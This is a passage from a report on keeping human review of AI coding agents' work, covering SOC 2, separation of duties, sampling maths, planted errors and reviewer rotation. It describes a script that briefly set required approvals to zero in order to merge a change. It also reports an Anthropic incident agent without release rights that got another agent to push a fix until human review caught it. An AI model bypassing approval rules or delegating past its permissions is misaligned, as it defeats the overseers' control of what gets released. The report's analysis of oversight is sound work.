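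SOC 2, an audit that software companies often undergo to reassure customers, is more flexible. Its change-management criterion, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes. Manji points out that it doesn't require review by two people, although Bashi AI chose to submit colleagues' approvals as evidence. A person working alone could try to satisfy the criterion with automated tests and a record of each decision, but an auditor may still ask what stops that person from bypassing the tests.

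An agent that uses a person's account can do whatever that account is allowed to do. Manji's account could approve changes, merge them and alter the approval rule. On 29 September 2026, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals, and letting only people change the rules, but had not tried this when the paper was written.

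GitHub applies a version of separation of duties to its own coding agent. According to Manji, the person who asked the agent for a change can't supply one of the required approvals. This rule treats the operator as the author, so someone working alone can't meet it honestly. They could approve the change from a second account, and the record would look the same as if a colleague had approved it.

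Murphy-Hill notes that guidelines from Debian, which maintains an operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request. A solo operator could meet such a rule only if reading their own agent's code counts as review. By contrast, the company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

### Evidence before removing a pilot

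Aviation offers an example of demanding evidence before removing a human check. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. Some aircraft makers and airlines have explored leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots.

A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that there was too little evidence to show that having one pilot fly while the other rests would be as safe as current two-pilot operations. The lone pilot could fall ill or fall asleep, and the resting pilot might need time to become fully alert after waking. The pilot at the controls would also have nobody to cross-check their actions.

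Nobody could show that flying with one pilot at the controls would be equally safe, and that was enough reason to keep the second pilot. The study didn't have to prove that the change would cause accidents. Software companies often remove human review without first showing that this is equally safe. The company that He and colleagues studied let many changes skip human review, and the researchers looked for harm afterwards.

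EASA's standard would be too demanding for most software, since errors in something like a holiday calendar don't endanger lives. A lone pilot can't satisfy a rule that requires two, but an operator who still has a colleague could apply the same idea before giving up the colleague's review. The colleague could review a random half of the changes for several months, and the operator could then compare how many errors go undetected in each half. If serious errors are rare, though, even a year of changes may be too few to show a difference.

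### What each practice costs

Most operators aren't required to have a second reader, but they can adopt several practices that restore part of the check. Developers in Murphy-Hill's survey preferred measures such as a review step before authors submit their work, though the survey didn't test how many errors this step catches.

The table uses the earlier example of an operator who can finish 48 changes a day without reading them, or 16 if they spend 20 minutes reading each one.

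| Practice | Evidence so far | Cost in speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller changes | Comparisons of past reviews | More reading time for the same amount of code |
| Limit on volume | Mostly recommended | From 48 changes a day to 16, if the operator reads them all |
| Named senior approver | Only recommended | Work waits for one busy person |
| Review by risk | Companies' own results | From 48 to 40, if the operator reads the riskiest tenth |
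| Random sampling | Established mathematics, but no trial as a substitute for review | From 48 to about 44, if the operator reads one change in 25 |
| Planted errors | Tested on visual searches and AI reviewers | 5% more reading, with one planted error per 20 real items |
| Rotating reviewers | Only recommended for AI-assisted work | Each new reviewer has to learn the project |
| Paid outside review | Required in some audits, but untested on agents' work | Fees and waiting time |

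### Smaller changes and limits on volume

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers, and 55% said that agent-written changes are difficult to review when they are large or affect many files. In a 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, Jason Cohen of SmartBear found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes, and he recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time. SmartBear sells code review software, and larger changes may contain fewer defects per line to begin with, for example when they mostly move existing code. A better test would plant the same errors in agents' changes and randomly choose which changes to split before review.

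Agents can split a change with almost no effort, but reviewing the pieces takes longer than reviewing the whole. Suppose a reviewer needs 10 minutes to understand what a change is for and another minute for every 10 lines. One change of 1,000 lines takes 110 minutes, while five changes of 200 lines take 150 minutes, or 36% longer.

Someone also has to check that the pieces work together. At Bashi AI, agents built a redesign as a chain of eight pull requests, and an engineer approved all eight within about ten minutes. An agent then took 58 seconds to merge seven of them down the chain, which left a single change of 1,325 lines across 56 files. The engineer had to approve this combined version too.

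Limiting how much work arrives also gives reviewers more time. *The Final Bottleneck* argues that when one stage of a process becomes much faster, people need to restrict what goes into it. It notes that OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests. By contrast, another open-source project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust, and sometimes stops accepting them for a while.

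The essay reports no error counts from before and after Pi adopted these limits. Limits also don't always reduce volume; submissions to arXiv rose despite its cap. Pi's filter controls who can submit as well as how much, so it should work better, but it turns away careful newcomers.

A solo operator can limit the volume of output, for example by giving agents no new tasks while more than five changes are unread. A program can enforce the limit, which helps because an operator in a hurry will be tempted to raise it. The limit makes time for self-review but doesn't provide an independent reader.

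### Amazon's reported approval rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had responded to outages in its online shop by making senior engineers check AI-assisted work. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change.

Amazon told the newspaper that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers didn't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

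Amazon does seem to have tightened its checks in another way. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, also based on other outlets' accounts of internal documents, reports that for 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems had to get additional approvals, document their changes and follow automated reliability checks.

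The claim that Amazon required senior approval for all AI-assisted changes is unconfirmed, and the company denies it. There is better evidence for a temporary rule that covered critical systems, apparently whether or not anyone had used AI. Amazon has also confirmed a separate safeguard, mandatory peer review for access to production systems (those customers are using), which it introduced after a disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025.

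The cause of the outages is also disputed. An early version of an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone removed that reference before staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon maintains that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who reviewed only code might not have prevented this, but a colleague who knew the wiki was outdated could have.

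Amazon hasn't published figures on whether the additional approvals reduced outages. The outage on 5 March reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders, so even a costly delay could be worthwhile if it prevented another such outage. The same delay probably wouldn't be worthwhile to prevent a bug that affects a few internal users.

A named approver may check more carefully than someone who thinks a colleague will also look, because everyone can trace a missed error to that person. In Cymek's experiment, people loafed less when they expected feedback on their own monitoring. But if the approver needs 30 minutes per change, the team can release no more than 16 changes in an eight-hour day, however many agents it runs. Someone working alone would have to hire an approver to use this practice.

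### Review by risk

Organisations can reduce that delay by sending only risky changes to a person. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half of 203 developers said they required extra human review for high-risk changes.

*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes several layers of review based on risk. Several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, examine every pull request. People review regulated or truly critical code, and some entire codebases require strict human approval. When AI approves a change, Anthropic records the reasons, and people review a sample of these changes that favours riskier ones. New AI reviewers start by posting comments that a person has to approve, and staff test them by trying to slip malicious changes past them.

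Fung writes in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that on the team behind Claude Code, Claude handles style, tests and bugs, while people with the relevant expertise review legal questions and security-sensitive code. She expects this division to change as models improve.

Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigates incidents but has no permission to release fixes. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review step caught this. Anthropic had limited what the first agent could do directly, but not what it could ask other agents to do.

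The evidence that Anthropic's policy reduces escaped errors is incomplete. Clinton estimates that the current automatic checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot. Those bugs had escaped the checks used at the time, so they were probably harder to find than average. But he doesn't report how many errors escape from changes approved by AI compared with changes approved by people.

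He also claims that the specialised AI reviewers don't share biases and blind spots. This is doubtful if they run on the same or similar models, given the studies of correlated errors between models.

Clinton cites a more concrete result from Intercom, a customer service software company that automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. If these figures cover the same period, downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. This is encouraging, but other improvements could explain it. Like Meta's results with automatic approval, the result shows that a company can safely let some changes through without a human reviewer, but it doesn't show that this would be safe for most changes.

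Choosing which changes to review by risk can make much better use of a reviewer's time than choosing them at random. In the earlier example where a tenth of changes are difficult, 1,000 changes contain about 6 serious errors on average, and 5 of them are in the 100 difficult changes. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and has time for 100 changes will catch about 3 by reading all the difficult ones, but only 0.35 by reading 100 at random.

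This works only if someone can tell which changes are risky. The rule that closed accounts after 30 days instead of 60 might take a single line of code, so an operator who doesn't know about the contracts would probably label it simple. It would help to base some labels on what a change affects, so that any change affecting payments, personal data or customers' accounts gets a human reviewer, regardless of size.

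*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) applies the same idea within a single change. Its tool, Spotlight, selects the few parts of an AI-written change that most need a person's attention and explains why. The researchers designed a test that compares Spotlight's choices with comments human reviewers made on real AI-written changes. The test can show whether Spotlight finds what reviewers already notice, but not whether reviewers who use it miss more errors in the parts it leaves out.

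A solo operator can label changes by risk and spend more time reviewing the dangerous ones, but this is still self-review if no one else reads those changes.

### What a random sample can show

An organisation that lets AI approve low-risk changes can have a person read a random sample of them to find out how many contain errors. If a share p of the changes are bad and the checker spots a share d of the bad ones, the chance of spotting at least one bad change in a sample of n is

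1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If 1% of changes are bad, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad change. A checker who spots only 60% of bad changes needs a sample of about 498 for a 95% chance of spotting at least one.

Once the total number of changes is large, the required sample hardly grows with it. About 299 are enough for either 10,000 changes or a million, so sampling saves the most time for people with the highest output. At two minutes each, reading 498 of Steinberger's January commits would take under 17 hours, compared with 220 hours for all of them, although the checker might catch far fewer than 60% of the errors at that speed. For someone who makes only 500 changes, five of them bad, even a perfect checker would need to read about 225 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

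An organisation can also use a sample to estimate the defect rate. Suppose a checker reads 498 changes and finds 6 bad ones, or 1.2%. If the checker catches 60% of bad changes, the true rate is probably about 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. That is precise enough to reveal a large increase, but not a rise from 1.5% to 2%. If the sample deliberately includes more risky changes, as Anthropic's does, the organisation has to correct for this or it will overestimate the overall rate.

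Sampling does very little to stop a rare, serious error. Suppose one change in 10,000 would delete customers' records. A random sample of 498 has about a 5% chance of including that change, so a checker who spots 60% of bad changes has only about a 3% chance of catching it. Even then, the check may come too late, since people often read samples after release.

A random sample can't show that rare errors are absent. If an error occurs once in 10,000 changes, a checker would have to read about 30,000 changes for a 95% chance of including one. If the checker catches only 60% of the errors they read, they would have to read about 50,000 for the same chance of spotting one. Random samples are useful for measuring common errors and finding out whether a process is getting worse. If a mistake could do irreversible harm, someone needs to check every change that could cause that harm before release.

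The operator can read the sample, but a colleague or an outsider will give a better estimate. An operator who misunderstood a customer's contract will count the changes based on that misunderstanding as correct, and a larger sample will not fix this.

### Planted errors

An organisation can estimate the share of errors a checker spots by planting errors and counting how many the checker finds. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Security staff learn straight away whether they missed one, so the images measure their attention and make weapons seem less rare.

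This second effect may be valuable in itself. In a 2007 series of visual search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when the targets became rare again. Nobody has shown that this works for people reviewing agents' code, which depends on understanding as well as attention.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test that used 65 defects planted in scientific code and 69 changes without planted defects. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, and an AI reviewer based on GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 46 of the other 47. The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 changes without planted defects, though most of its objections named real weaknesses.

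The researchers also used a language model to check why the reviewer had rejected each defective change. In 44 of the 46 cases, the reason was the planted defect. Organisations that test human reviewers should also check their reasons, because a reviewer who rejects a dangerous change over a badly named variable may approve it once the author fixes the name.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%. If they also find 30 real errors in the same work, there were probably about 50, so about 20 remain. This estimate is rough because 20 planted errors is a small sample. The true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would leave between 7 and 53 real errors. The method also assumes the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, but people who invent errors may choose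 ones that are too obvious.

Someone who works alone can have a program secretly plant errors in the changes they review. The program must also block those changes from release, or any planted error the operator misses will become a real fault. The test measures how carefully the operator reads code, but not whether they asked for the right thing.

### Rotating reviewers and paying outsiders

Companies can also change who does the checking. In the United States, the lead and reviewing partners on a listed company's audit must hand over to someone else after five years, partly so that they don't become too comfortable with the client. Reviewers of agents' work might benefit from much shorter periods. In the study of 400 GitHub reviewers, approval rates rose with experience. Someone new to an agent's code might question things that a regular reviewer no longer notices.

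Rotation also has a serious disadvantage, because reviewers who don't know the code tend to miss subtle problems. If each new reviewer needs a month to learn a project and moves on after three, a third of reviews come from people who are still learning. Nobody has randomly rotated reviewers of AI-assisted work to find out whether fresh attention makes up for this. A solo operator has nobody to rotate with, and switching between AI reviewers is a weaker substitute.

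An operator without colleagues can pay an outsider to review their work. If a freelance programmer charges $120 an hour and needs 20 minutes for each change, reviewing all 48 of the operator's daily changes would cost $1,920 and take 16 hours, enough work for two reviewers. Reviewing only the five riskiest would cost $200. The operator would have to wait for the result, perhaps until the next day, but could work on other changes in the meantime.

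The outside reviewer will probably know little about the business, so the operator should supply the contracts and the customer's original request, not just the code. It may also help the reviewer to work out what the program should do in a few cases before reading the operator's instructions. A reviewer who has read that customers get 60 days to pay will expect an account to stay open after 45 days, and will notice if the program closes it. Both engineers at Bashi AI likewise said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data.

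A reviewer may hesitate to criticise an operator they depend on for future work. Bug bounties, which pay people for each security flaw they report, avoid this problem. Anthropic uses a bug bounty and hires outsiders to test the security of major launches. But bounty hunters usually examine software after release and have little reason to report other errors, such as a refund rule that contradicts a contract. No study cited in this report measures how many errors paid reviewers catch in agents' work.
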